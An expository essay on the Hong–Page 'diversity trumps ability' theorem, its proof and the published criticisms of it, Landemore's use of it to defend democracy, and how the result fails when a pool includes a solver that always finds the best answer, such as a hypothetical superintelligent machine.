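# The Hong–Page theorem and a near-perfect problem solver

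## The Hong–Page theorem and the case for democracy built on it

The Hong–Page theorem gives mathematical conditions under which a random group from a large pool of capable problem solvers does better than a group of the pool's top individual performers. Lu Hong, a professor of finance at Loyola University, and Scott Page, who teaches complex systems, political science and economics at the University of Michigan, published it in 2004. It is usually summarized with Page's phrase "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore has since used it as a main support for her argument that democracies decide better than any ruling elite could.

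*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) introduces its result with a hiring decision. An organisation with a hard problem tests how well each of 1,000 applicants would do on it alone. The scores run from 60% to 90%, so every applicant is capable. The organisation could hire the top scorer, the 20 people with the next-highest scores, or 20 applicants at random. Earlier research favoured the 20 high scorers over the top scorer, since more people search more possibilities, but it gave little guidance on choosing between 20 high scorers and 20 random applicants. The high scorers are individually better, but the random hires probably think less alike. Hong and Page give conditions under which the organisation should hire the random 20.

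### Solvers, values and sticking points

In Hong and Page's model, a problem is a set of possible solutions and a value function that scores each one. For example, the solutions might be designs for a petrol engine, scored by efficiency. All solvers use the same value function, so they agree on which solutions are better. A solver starts with one solution, considers certain others, moves whenever one of them scores higher, and stops when none does. The solution where the solver stops is a sticking point, or local optimum. It may be the best solution overall, or only better than the alternatives this solver considers.

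Page (2007) gives a cooking example in *Making the Difference*. A cook finds her squash soup bland and reaches for the cumin. Curry is next to it on the rack, so she smells that too and decides to use it. If she had arranged her jars by colour, she might have ended up with cinnamon. Page calls the arrangement a perspective, a way of representing the possibilities that determines which ones are next to each other. He calls the habit of checking the neighbouring jars a heuristic. Cognitive diversity is difference in perspectives or heuristics. Hong and Page distinguish it from differences of race, gender or age, though both think the two often go together because people's lives shape how they look at problems.

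To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the rack holds five jars and the soup takes one spice. Two cooks follow the same rule. Each tries the spices on either side of the current one, switches to the better of them if it improves the soup, and stops when neither does. One cook keeps the jars in alphabetical order, and the other keeps them by colour (curry, cumin, nutmeg, cinnamon, paprika).

| Starting spice | Value of that soup | Alphabetical cook ends with | Colour cook ends with |
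|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon | 0.6 | Cinnamon (0.6) | Nutmeg (1.0) |
| Cumin | 0.4 | Nutmeg (1.0) | Nutmeg (1.0) |
| Curry | 0.8 | Nutmeg (1.0) | Curry (0.8) |
| Nutmeg | 1.0 | Nutmeg (1.0) | Nutmeg (1.0) |
| Paprika | 0.2 | Nutmeg (1.0) | Nutmeg (1.0) |
| Average over all starts | | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The alphabetical cook gets stuck at two spices, nutmeg and cinnamon. Cinnamon is at the end of her shelf, and its only neighbour, cumin, is worse, so a search that starts at cinnamon stays there. The colour cook gets stuck at curry for a similar reason. The bottom row gives each cook's ability, which in this model is the average value a solver reaches over all starting points. By that measure, the colour cook is better.

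If a restaurant hires two cooks who both work exactly like the colour cook, the second adds nothing. A search that begins at curry still stops there, and the pair averages 0.96. If it hires one cook of each kind, each can continue when the other is stuck. The colour cook carries on from cinnamon to nutmeg, and the alphabetical cook carries on from curry to nutmeg. This pair averages 1.0, so replacing one of the stronger cooks with a weaker one improves the team.

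The result depends on the fact that any group can stop only at a solution where every member is stuck, because a member who could improve on it would do so. Hong and Page point out that this holds however the members cooperate, whether or not they take turns. How they cooperate still matters when they share several sticking points, since it affects which one they reach from a given start. If the only sticking point they share is the best solution, they always reach it.

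The model leaves out much that determines how well real teams do. Hong and Page say it does not include communication or learning, and they warn that groups of people from different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust.

### Page's four conditions

As an assistant professor at Caltech, Page built a computer model for fun and found, to his surprise, that random groups of simulated solvers kept beating groups of the best ones. He asked Hong to help him work out what had to be true for this to happen. His 2007 article presents the answer as four conditions, in a form meant for managers.

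1. The problem is difficult: no individual solver always locates the best solution. This is the Difficulty condition.
2. The solvers are all smart. Page's more exact wording is that one could write down a list of each solver's sticking points. His example of a breach is a crowd of anthropologists and economists let loose in a physics laboratory in the hope of cold fusion.
3. For any solution short of the best, some of the solvers in the pool can find an improvement. This is the Diversity condition. The improvement may be tiny, and nobody has to leap straight to the best answer.
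4. The pool is large, and each team has more than a handful of members. From a pool of only 15, Page notes, the best ten should beat a random ten, because with so few people to choose from the best ten will be diverse anyway.

Page concludes that when all four conditions hold, the random group will almost always outperform the group of the best solvers. His explanation is that the best solvers tend to see and search a problem in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places, and that the top few become more alike as the pool of candidates grows. He still considers ability important, since the second condition requires everyone to have a fair amount of it, but he claims that diversity matters more than ability once people meet that requirement.

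The list is less precise than the theorem. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) calls the informal statements aimed at democratic theorists inaccurate, and Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that the full set of assumptions comes close to assuming the conclusion. Political theorists nonetheless adopted the popular version.

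### Landemore's argument

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) begins with the claim that a group's intelligence depends on its members' average ability and their cognitive diversity. She divides democratic decisions into deliberation, where people identify problems and propose solutions, and a vote that follows. Because deliberation is problem solving, she applies the Hong–Page theorem to it and concludes that diversity matters more than ability at this stage. For the vote, she relies on a separate result of Page's about pooling predictions, which she takes to show that diversity matters as much as ability.

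Landemore says that a little diversity can make up for a lot of individual incompetence, and she illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The jury begins almost unanimous for conviction. The one dissenter has only a vague doubt and could not have got much further by himself. As the jurors argue, each contributes something the others had missed, and together they reach an acquittal that none of them would have reached alone.

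She then makes her own addition to Hong and Page. If diversity is what a deliberating body needs most, she argues, the easiest way to get it is to include more people. People differ in their native talents and life experiences, so including more of them brings variety without anyone planning for it. Selecting people for their intelligence works against variety, since those with the same schooling and profession tend to think alike. She accepts that a wider membership may lower average ability, but holds that the gain in diversity can outweigh the loss. She calls this principle the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem", although it rests on these assumptions about people and is not a mathematical result in the way the original is.

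One could object that seating a few experts from each relevant field would provide diversity more efficiently. Landemore replies that this works only if somebody knows beforehand which kinds of expertise politics will require, and she thinks nobody does. In her view, the only expert anyone can identify in advance on general questions about the public good is the whole group. Because millions of people cannot hold a conversation, she proposes representatives, preferably chosen by lottery, since a random sample is likely to keep more of the population's diversity than an election would.

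Landemore concludes in *Democratic Reason* that for most political problems, given proper deliberation and a proper use of majority rule, democracy is likely to decide better than any non-democratic procedure, "such as a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes this line in *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?*, a post for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, and points out that "any" covers even a system that denies the vote to only the bottom 5% of citizens. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) goes further and argues that Hong and Page's results favour at least some of democracy's rivals.

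Those rivals are forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more or decide better. They range from Brennan's mild restriction of the franchise to Plato's philosopher-kings. Epistocracy is a standing worry for anyone who defends democracy by the quality of its decisions. If politics has better and worse answers, then presumably some people are better at finding them, and why shouldn't they rule? The philosopher David Estlund, who has pressed this worry, replies that nobody's expertise is beyond the reasonable objections of other citizens. Landemore is instead willing to suppose that some people know better on particular issues, but argues that the group as a whole is still more reliable across the full range of issues.

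Unlike Estlund's reply, Landemore's can persuade someone who cares only about results. It is also more vulnerable, because it depends on a claim about who finds better answers, which can turn out false when a new candidate appears. Estlund's objection to the expert would stand however good the expert became.

### Difficult for whom

Landemore regards the theorem's conditions as fairly undemanding. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, she says the first requires only that the problem be somewhat difficult, because "we do not need a group to solve easy problems". Page makes the same point with a standard engineering question, which an engineer can answer correctly and on which an interdisciplinary team would waste its time. Such a team could help with a harder problem, such as designing an aircraft engine.

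In the model, whether a problem is difficult depends as much on who is in the pool as on the problem itself. The soup was difficult for the two cooks because each had a starting point from which she failed. If we add a third cook who tries all five jars, the Difficulty condition no longer holds, although the soup hasn't changed. Landemore has human solvers in mind when she treats politics as difficult, and she is surely right about them, since no citizen, minister or panel of economists finds the best policy every time.

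A superintelligent machine would be a new kind of member for the pool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularize the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name, uses it for an intellect that is far better than humans in virtually every domain. Many problems that are hard for everybody else might be easy for such a machine, and by Landemore's own gloss, nobody needs a group for easy problems. If the machine were also benevolent, in the sense of scoring outcomes as the citizens do, it would be a very strong candidate for the dictator that democracy is supposed to outperform in her argument.

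But Bostrom's standard compares the machine with people, whereas the Difficulty condition compares each solver with the best possible answer. Suppose the best human averages 0.6 on some problem and a machine averages 0.95. The machine is far better than any human, but from some starting points it still misses the best answer. If it does as well elsewhere, it is superintelligent and also satisfies the Difficulty condition. Taken literally, the condition excludes only a machine that always finds the best answer, which Bostrom's definition does not require.

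Page seems not to have wanted his condition read so literally. He adds in a footnote that if the best solver finds the best solution 99.9% of the time, the random group will not outperform the group of the best. Yet such a solver still meets the condition, because it does not *always* find the best solution. Whether Landemore's argument applies to a superintelligent machine therefore depends both on whether the machine is perfect and on how much room its rare failures leave for a random group to do better.

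## How the proof works and what each assumption does

Page's four conditions paraphrase a more exact theorem. In it, X is a finite set of possible solutions, and the value function V gives each one a score from 0 to 1. Only one solution, x∗, scores 1. Hong and Page ignore how a solver searches and represent it as a function φ, where φ(x) is the solution at which a search starting from x stops. They make five assumptions about the solvers in the pool.

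- No solver makes things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. It follows that φ(x∗) = x∗, so a solver who starts at the best solution stays there.
- A solver who has stopped is finished: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Sending the same solver out again from its own sticking point changes nothing.
- Difficulty: for every solver there is at least one start x with φ(x) ≠ x∗.
- Diversity: for every solution x other than x∗ there is at least one solver with φ(x) ≠ x.
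- Uniqueness: exactly one solver has the highest ability.

A solver's ability is now an average weighted by the chance that a search begins at each starting point. These chances are the same for all solvers, and every solution has a nonzero chance of being the start. A solver that fails from even one unlikely start therefore has an ability below 1.

About teamwork, the theorem assumes no more than held for the two cooks, that a group stops only where every member is stuck.

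Suppose an employer draws solvers from the pool at random, and every solver has a positive chance of being picked on each draw. The same solver can be picked more than once, so each member of the pool is really a type of solver with unlimited copies. The employer draws N₁ solvers to make the random group. In a separate round, the employer draws a larger number, N, and keeps the N₁ with the highest ability as the best group. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N at which the random group scores higher than the best group. These sizes can depend on how the draws turn out, so they aren't fixed in advance.

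### An example with three solvers

Romaniega gives a small pool that meets all the assumptions. It has four solutions, a to d, and three solvers.

| Start | Value | φ₁ stops at | φ₂ stops at | φ₃ stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Ability | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

All four starts are equally likely. From them, φ₁ reaches values of 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, which average 3/4. φ₂ reaches 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, while φ₃ reaches 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and both average 11/16. So φ₁ is the unique best solver. It fails to reach 1 from a and b, and the other two fail from three starts each, so the problem is difficult for all three. The Diversity condition also holds, because φ₁ and φ₃ can move on from a, φ₂ can move on from b, and φ₁ can move on from c.

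When φ₁ and φ₂ work together from a, φ₁ moves to b and gets stuck. φ₂ then moves from b to c and gets stuck, and φ₁ moves from c to d. The only solution where both get stuck is d, so the pair reaches d from every start and scores 1, while two copies of φ₁ still score 3/4.

| Team | Shared sticking points | Average value reached |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₁ | b, d | 3/4 |
| φ₁ and φ₃ | b, d | 3/4 |
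| φ₂ and φ₃ | c, d | 13/16 |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | d | 1 |

φ₃ adds nothing to φ₁, because it gets stuck everywhere that φ₁ does. The team of φ₂ and φ₃ is more interesting. Romaniega says that in this pool a group without φ₁ cannot outperform φ₁, but that is a slip. From a, φ₃ moves to b and φ₂ moves on to c. From b, φ₂ goes to c directly. The two weaker solvers therefore average 13/16, which is more than the best solver's 3/4. They cannot get from c to d, since only φ₁ makes that move. A group in this pool needs the best solver in order to be perfect, but not in order to beat the best solver.

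### The three steps of the proof

Hong and Page first show that a random group becomes perfect if it is large enough. Take any solution short of the best. By the Diversity condition, someone in the pool can move on from it. Let m be the probability of drawing whichever solver is least likely to come up. Each draw then has a chance of at least m of bringing in someone who can move on from this solution, so the chance that all N₁ members are stuck there is at most (1 − m)^N₁. If |X| is the number of solutions, |X| − 1 of them fall short of the best. Adding up their chances gives an upper limit on the probability that the group shares any sticking point besides x∗:

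(|X| − 1)(1 − m)^N₁

In the three-solver pool, with each solver equally likely to come up, m is 1/3 and the limit is 3 × (2/3)^N₁, which is about 5% for a group of ten and less than 0.1% for a group of twenty. The actual chance that φ₁ or φ₂ never comes up in a group of ten is about 3.5%.

A new member can remove a shared sticking point but cannot create one, so once x∗ is the only one left, the group scores 1 however many more solvers join. If the draws continue, the group eventually reaches that point with probability one. This result, Lemma 1 in the 2004 paper, needs the Diversity condition, independent draws, and the assumption that a group stops only where all its members are stuck. It doesn't need the Difficulty condition or a unique best solver.

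Under the uniqueness assumption, a single solver, φ∗, has the highest ability. By the law of large numbers, the share of φ∗ among the N draws approaches its probability of being drawn. The employer can therefore make N so large that φ∗ appears more than N₁ times and takes every place in the best group. A solver that restarts from the point where it got stuck makes no progress, so N₁ copies of φ∗ do exactly as well as one.

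Under the Difficulty condition, φ∗ fails from at least one start. Every start has a positive probability, so the ability of φ∗, written E(V; φ∗), is less than 1. By Lemma 1, there is an N₁ for which the random group's expected performance is closer to 1 than E(V; φ∗) is. The employer then picks an N large enough to fill the best group with copies of φ∗, and the random group outperforms the best group.

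In the three-solver pool, a random group of ten beats φ₁ whenever it contains φ₂ and at least one solver of another type, which happens about 98% of the time. If the employer draws 60 solvers and keeps the best ten, about 20 of the 60 should be φ₁. Copies of φ₁ will then almost always fill all ten places, giving the best group a score of 3/4.

The employer would do better with fewer candidates. Drawing only ten and keeping all ten amounts to choosing another random group, which has about a 96.5% chance of being perfect. Romaniega calls this paradoxical and attributes it to the rule that lets the same solver be drawn repeatedly. He also thinks Landemore misread the effect of the draw's size. She counts a large initial population among the things that make the random group diverse, but in the proof that diversity comes from a large N₁, and the effect of a large N is to make the best group uniform.

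### Copies instead of applicants

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Davis, retells the proof with a die to show how odd the comparison is. In her version, the pool has six solvers, one for each face, and Agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws make the random group, which very probably includes all six. Then 10,000 throws produce far more than fifty copies of Agent 1, so the best fifty are all Agent 1. The random group will probably outperform them. This comparison makes sense for algorithms, which can be copied, but not for hiring, since an employer cannot pick fifty people from six applicants.

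In the 2004 paper's hiring story, the 20 high scorers are 20 different people. Romaniega argues that the theorem does not cover this case. The theorem compares many copies of one imperfect solver with a group that has drawn enough different solvers to beat those copies. Suppose the employer had two jobs to fill and one applicant of each type from the three-solver pool. φ₂ and φ₃ tie for second place, so the two top scorers could be φ₁ and φ₂, and no team could beat them.

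Thompson and Romaniega are right that the theorem does not establish that a company should prefer 20 random applicants to its 20 highest scorers. That choice depends on how much those particular high scorers get stuck in the same places.

### What fails without each assumption

Without the Difficulty condition, φ∗ might always find the best solution, and the random group could not outperform it. If a second copy of a solver could improve on the first one's result, the best group might do better than φ∗ alone, and the proof would no longer work.

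Romaniega shows that the uniqueness assumption can fail even when all starts are equally likely and no two solutions have the same value, contrary to what Hong and Page say. To illustrate his construction with numbers, let a, b, c and d have the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver moves only from c, to d. Another moves only from a and b, to c in both cases. Both have an ability of 0.625 and tie for best. A best group that includes both reaches d from every start, so no random group can beat it.

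The tie breaks if c is worth 0.51 instead of 0.5, because the solver who moves to c then has an ability of 0.6325 and is the best on its own. With a large enough draw, the best group consists of copies of that solver, so its score drops from 1 to about 0.63 and the theorem holds again. Hong and Page can reasonably call such exact ties exceptional. But real tests of ability have errors, and an employer whose test could not distinguish 0.6325 from 0.625 would probably hire both types and get a perfect team. The theorem needs an employer who can identify the single best type exactly and hires nobody else.

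Romaniega also relaxes the assumption that no solver makes things worse, and proves a rival theorem he calls "Ability Trumps Diversity". In his diverse group, one member moves from one solution to a worse one. He adds a rule that the group stops if members disagree, meaning that one reverses another's move, so this group sometimes stops before reaching x∗. He compares it with a less varied group whose members never make things worse. From some starting points they all know the best answer, and from every other starting point at least one of them can find an improvement. This second group always reaches x∗, so it does better than the diverse group.

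The rival theorem doesn't show that ability can do without diversity, since the winning group is still diverse enough to be perfect. Romaniega says he attributes no social content to the result and offers it to show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. But the result does point to a real danger that one harmful contributor can stall an otherwise good group if the group has no way of getting past a disagreement.

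The Diversity condition is stronger than the conclusion requires. Romaniega's shorter proof needs only one solution where φ∗ gets stuck and one other solver who can improve on that solution. If φ∗ goes first, the pair never does worse than φ∗ alone and sometimes does better. A long enough series of draws will include both. However, the proof doesn't address the order in which they work. If the other solver went first, the pair might get stuck at a different point and could end up with a worse solution than φ∗ would have found alone. The full Diversity condition removes this problem, because a group whose only shared sticking point is x∗ will reach it whatever order its members work in.

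*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that no pool of solvers can satisfy both the Difficulty and the Diversity conditions when there are only two options. By the Diversity condition, some solver must be able to move from the worse option, and the only other option is the better one. That solver therefore finds the best option from either starting point, which violates the Difficulty condition. So the theorem cannot support democratic deliberation over a yes-or-no question, such as a typical referendum.

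With more options, both conditions can hold. The only improvement on the second-best solution is x∗, so the pool must still contain a solver that reaches x∗ from there but fails to reach it from some other start. In the three-solver pool, φ₁ is that solver.

### Ties between solutions

Thompson found an error in the theorem as Hong and Page published it. Her counterexample has four solutions, two of them equally good, and three solvers, ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃. The values below follow Romaniega's version, which scales them so that the best is 1.

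| Start | Value | ψ₁ stops at | ψ₂ stops at | ψ₃ stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | d | c | b |
| b | 2/3 | b | c | b |
| c | 2/3 | c | c | b |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

All the published assumptions hold. In particular, at least one solver moves from every solution except d, since ψ₂ moves from b to c and ψ₃ moves from c to b. But b and c have the same value, so neither move is an improvement. A group that starts at b or c can go back and forth between them forever, since no solver moves from either one to d. The best solver, ψ₁, averages 5/6, and all three together can do no better.

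The proof has a gap in Lemma 1. Hong and Page say the Diversity condition means that someone can always find an improvement, but the formula φ(x) ≠ x only requires that someone moves, possibly to a solution of equal value. Thompson fixes this by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. A move that doesn't lower the value must then raise it, and the proof works.

In a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Page called Thompson's counterexample erroneous, saying it violates a condition in his book that, for any solution short of the best, some of the solvers can locate one of higher value. Romaniega objects that those words are not in the book. The book's condition is that each solution other than the best is not a local optimum for some of the solvers, and he thinks Thompson's example satisfies it.

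Page has a better case here than Romaniega allows. The 2004 paper's introduction to its model defines a solution as a local optimum for a solver if none of the others she considers has a higher value. By that definition, b is a local optimum for ψ₂, since c is no better, and c is one for ψ₃. Both are also local optima for ψ₁, so Thompson's example fails the book's condition. The formal part of the paper uses a looser definition that lets solvers move between equally good solutions. Thompson refuted the theorem as printed, but the example does not work against the model Hong and Page described a few pages earlier.

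Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, is much harsher on Thompson. He calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem", although he sees considerable value in her discussion of randomization. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, he points out that shoppers who are indifferent between another apple and another orange still reach the cashier. He concludes that a simple tie-breaking rule is enough to repair the theorem.

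A tie-breaking rule isn't enough. As Romaniega answers, it would make the group settle on b or c, but nobody can get from either of them to d. The theorem can be fixed by requiring that, for every solution short of the best, someone can reach one of strictly higher value. Romaniega accepts that this works, but complains that it makes the theorem even more trivial.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson thinks the corrected theorem has "no mathematical interest and little content". In her summary, one person working alone sometimes fails, the whole group working together always succeeds, and so the group does better. Romaniega similarly reduces it to two hypotheses, that the best agent is imperfect and that the diverse group can always solve the problem. Page once said that the theorem is a logical truth, like Pythagoras's. Romaniega replies that a logical truth can be trivial, as "if p and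 q, then p and q" is.

This description of the mathematics is nearly right. The Diversity condition implies that a group is perfect, though it does not literally state this, and the argument is short. If every solution short of the best can be improved by someone in the pool, and there are only finitely many solutions, the whole pool working together must eventually reach x∗. The probability theory only guarantees that random draws will include the solvers needed. Romaniega remarks that this part of the argument would work just as well for coloured stones in a box.

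A short proof can still be worth having if people had overlooked its conclusion. Conor Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing a relay team, where any coach would take the fastest runners. Many people infer from such cases that one should always pick the best individuals. He thinks Hong and Page show that this is not a conceptual truth, because it is false in at least one model of group problem solving. That seems fair, and the three-solver pool is enough to show it. Thompson says that nobody should be surprised when the best agent plus some others outperforms copies of the best agent. That is true of the groups in the proof, but a group of only φ₂ and φ₃ also outperforms copies of φ₁.

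The theorem provides less support for Page's explanation that diversity wins because the best solvers think alike. In the proof, the members of the best group are identical because only one type of solver has the top score and the employer can draw it repeatedly. Hong and Page call this an artefact of the finite version and say that in a more general version, under reasonable conditions, the best solvers are similar but need not be identical. But Romaniega points out that one of those conditions already places the top performers close to the best one. Neither version shows whether the ablest solvers really do get stuck in the same places, which is an empirical question.

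Researchers still use a looser version of the theorem. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) acknowledges criticism of the theorem's rigour but summarizes it as the claim that the more diverse of two similarly sized groups generally outperforms the more competent one. The formal result only compares a random group with copies of the best solver, and, as Thompson observes, it does not define a measure of a group's diversity.

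Romaniega notes that if the assumptions held in politics, a large enough random assembly would always find the best policy, and its members would unanimously accept it. Landemore herself says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so he accuses her of defending the assumptions while rejecting one of their consequences. The objection is sound against anyone who applies the theorem exactly as it stands, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a varied assembly would do better than the best individual. An assembly can do that without being perfect, as φ₂ and φ₃ show.

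With ties excluded, the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. But Landemore needs the conclusion to be true of actual politics. That requires the best available decision-maker to fail sometimes, and other people to be able to improve on the answers where it gets stuck. The theorem assumes both, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

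## A solver that always finds the best answer

Suppose the pool gains a solver ω with ω(x) = x∗ for every x, so that its search ends at the best solution wherever it begins. The cook who tries all five jars is a solver of this kind. Thompson describes another, an algorithm that checks the value of every point. Hong and Page exclude such solvers with the Difficulty condition and do not work out what would happen if one were included. The derivations below apply their published definitions and proof to the enlarged pool.

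Page states the main consequence in his 2007 article: "Without this condition, diversity cannot trump ability." He reasons that the group of the best solvers includes the perfect one, so it always finds the best solution. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the random group does worse or equally well.

### Which assumptions still hold

ω meets the basic requirements for a solver. It never makes things worse, because no solution has a higher value than x∗, and sending it out again from x∗ changes nothing.

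The Difficulty condition fails, because ω never misses. The other solvers can be as fallible as before, since a single exception breaks the condition.

The Diversity condition holds because ω can move on from every solution except the best. It would hold even if all the other solvers got stuck in the same places, so it no longer shows whether they differ from one another. Tied solutions are no longer an obstacle either, because ω can get from b or c to d, which no solver in Thompson's counterexample could do.

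The assumption of a unique best solver also holds. Every start has a positive probability and only x∗ has a value of 1, so a solver can match ω's ability of 1 only if it reaches x∗ from every start, which makes it the same solver as ω. Adding ω restores uniqueness even in Romaniega's example, where two solvers tie for best.

The proof fails at its last step, which requires the random group to score higher than the best solver. When ω is the best solver, it scores 1, so the random group would have to score more than 1.

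### The conclusion fails as well

The theorem's conclusion can hold in cases its proof doesn't cover. For example, we can add a fourth solver, φ₄, to Romaniega's three-solver pool. It moves from a to c and stays put everywhere else. Its ability is 3/4, which ties with φ₁, so there is no longer a unique best solver and the theorem does not apply. But φ₁ and φ₄ both get stuck at b, so a best group made up of these two types fails from b. A large random group still does better, because it will almost certainly include φ₁ and φ₂ and reach d from every start.

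The theorem's conclusion is false when ω is in the pool. Each draw produces ω with probability μ(ω), which is above zero because every solver has some chance of being picked. Suppose ω comes up on the first draw for the best group. It has the top score, so it gets a place however many more solvers the employer draws and however many places there are. A group that includes ω can stop only at x∗, so the best group scores 1. The random group cannot score more than 1, so it does not do better for any sizes N₁ and N.

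This happens with probability μ(ω). Suitable group sizes therefore exist with probability at most 1 − μ(ω), but according to the theorem they exist with probability 1.

If ω does not come up first, the random group may still win at some sizes, but only when the employer stops drawing before ω appears. The chance that ω is missing from all N draws is (1 − μ(ω))^N, which approaches zero as N grows. In the original proof, N had to be large so that copies of φ∗ would fill the best group and limit its score. Here a large N makes it nearly certain that the best group contains at least one copy of ω, which is enough to make the group perfect.

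The Difficulty condition is more important than Hong and Page suggest when they say it "simply necessitates the group setting". Any solver that violates it is a perfect solver, so the argument above applies to every pool in which the condition fails. Its failure is never harmless, though the uniqueness assumption can sometimes fail without harm.

### The three-solver pool with a perfect member

Here is Romaniega's pool again with ω added.

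| Start | Value | φ₁ stops at | φ₂ stops at | φ₃ stops at | ω stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b | d |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b | d |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c | d |
| d | 1 | d | d | d | d |
| Ability | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 1 |

If all four solvers are equally likely to come up, μ(ω) is 1/4, so at least a quarter of the time there are no group sizes at which the random group wins. Suppose the employer again draws 60 solvers and keeps the best ten. The chance that none of the 60 is ω is about 3 in 100 million, so the best group now almost always scores 1, whereas before it almost always scored 3/4.

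The random group rarely does worse. A group from this pool is perfect if it contains ω or both φ₁ and φ₂, and only about 0.2% of groups formed by ten random draws meet neither condition.

If only the best group may include ω, and the random group has to come from the original three solvers, ten draws still produce both φ₁ and φ₂ about 96.5% of the time. The random group then ties with ω. Random groups of ten score about 0.992 on average. With twenty members, the chance of a tie rises to about 99.9%.

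### Why the result is a tie

The same thing happens in any pool that meets the theorem's conditions. Lemma 1, which shows that a large random group is perfect, uses the Diversity condition but not the Difficulty condition. If all the assumptions hold in a pool of human solvers that excludes ω, a large enough random group from that pool will, with probability one, reach x∗ from every start. The group scores 1, as ω does, and adding ω leaves the score at 1.

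The assumptions that let a crowd beat the experts therefore do so by ensuring that the crowd always finds the best answer. No one can outperform such a crowd, and it can only tie with a machine that also always finds the best answer.

Thompson allows for this in passing when she says that the algorithm that checks every point works better than any combination of others, "unless they collectively also always return x∗". She is discussing Hong and Page's computer simulation, where this exception rarely applies. Under the theorem's assumptions, however, a large random group always returns x∗. Romaniega treats this as a sign that the assumptions are unrealistic, and does not ask how the group would compare with a perfect individual.

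A tie is still a problem for Landemore, who expects democracy to decide better than even a benevolent dictator. If ω is the dictator, democracy can at best match its results under the theorem's assumptions.

Any group that includes ω scores 1, so the tie doesn't favour dictatorship. The theorem assumes that no solver moves away from x∗, so people who could never have found the best solution will still accept it when ω reaches it. An assembly with ω as an ordinary member, or as an adviser whose suggestions anyone can take up, would decide as well as ω ruling alone.

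Landemore makes a similar assumption about human members. In a passage Romaniega quotes, she says that one more uninformed voice can at most delay a deliberation, not spoil it. That is true in Hong and Page's model, but it may not be true if some members make things worse.

Suppose ω works with a partner who stays put at a, b and c but moves from d to c. Under the rule in Romaniega's rival theorem, a group stops when one member reverses another's move, and it keeps the solution it had before the reversed move. If the group starts at c and ω goes first, ω moves to d, the partner moves back to c, and the group settles on c. From the other three starts, it ends at d. The pair averages 15/16, less than ω scores alone. The loss requires both a harmful member and a rule that lets that member veto ω's move.

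### What the crowd needs for a tie

A crowd has to be much better to tie with ω than to beat the best human. In the three-solver pool, φ₂ and φ₃ together score 13/16, which beats φ₁ but does not match ω. Someone defending a real assembly against the best human expert can argue that the assembly only has to be better than the expert, not perfect. That argument does not work against a perfect solver, because any failure puts the assembly behind.

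An assembly can fall short because it is too small. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would know how to improve on a particular bad policy. A randomly chosen assembly of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including such a person. It would need around 30,000 members for the chance to reach 95%. Lemma 1 guarantees that some size is large enough, but that size may be far larger than is practical for Landemore's assemblies chosen by lottery. The assembly of 500 might still do better than any individual citizen.

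A larger group can't improve on a solution if nobody in the population can. In Hong and Page's simulation, for example, 2,000 points on a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. In one version, each solver could check three points up to 20 steps ahead, and random groups of ten averaged about 96. The highest of the 2,000 values should be about 99.95, so a solver that checked every point would have beaten the groups' average by nearly 4.

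Thompson explains why the random groups were not perfect. A solver at the second-best point can improve only by reaching the best point, so all the solvers will get stuck at the second-best point unless the best is within the next 20 positions. The chance of that is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the Diversity condition fails, and even a team of all 6,840 possible solvers could not always find the best point. Getting stuck at the second-best point matters little because it is nearly as good as the best, but Thompson notes that solvers can also get stuck at the third-best point and further down.

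People may also stop deliberating while some of them could still improve the answer. The theorem assumes that a group stops only at an answer that no member can improve. Landemore accepts that real deliberation seldom ends in unanimity, so she cannot use the theorem to show that an actual assembly would match ω.

It thus follows from the mathematics that the theorem does not cover a pool containing a perfect solver, and that its conclusion is false for such a pool. The further claim that ability beats diversity in this case depends on whether real crowds fall short of perfection. If they do, the perfect solver, ω, outperforms them by the amount of that shortfall.

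It would be surprising if assemblies never missed the best policy. Page jokes that the only organisations that always make the best decisions are in introductory economics books. He is explaining why firms with one shared way of seeing a problem should hire outside consultants, so his remark isn't evidence about large and varied assemblies. But anyone who thinks an assembly could match a perfect solver on difficult political questions would need to show that it never misses the best policy, and Landemore does not claim this.

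Some philosophers make it true by definition that the machine decides better than people. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* uses the term AI epistocracy for rule by a machine whose decisions are more likely to be right than those of any person or group of people. This is a reasonable starting point for that paper, which is about what would be wrong with such rule even if the machine decided better. But the definition is not evidence that a machine would do better than everyone together. Under the theorem's assumptions, no machine could meet the definition, because a large enough group of people would never be wrong.

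### What a perfect solver is perfect at

A solver is perfect only for a particular set of solutions, set of starting points and value function. If any of these changes, the solver may no longer be perfect.

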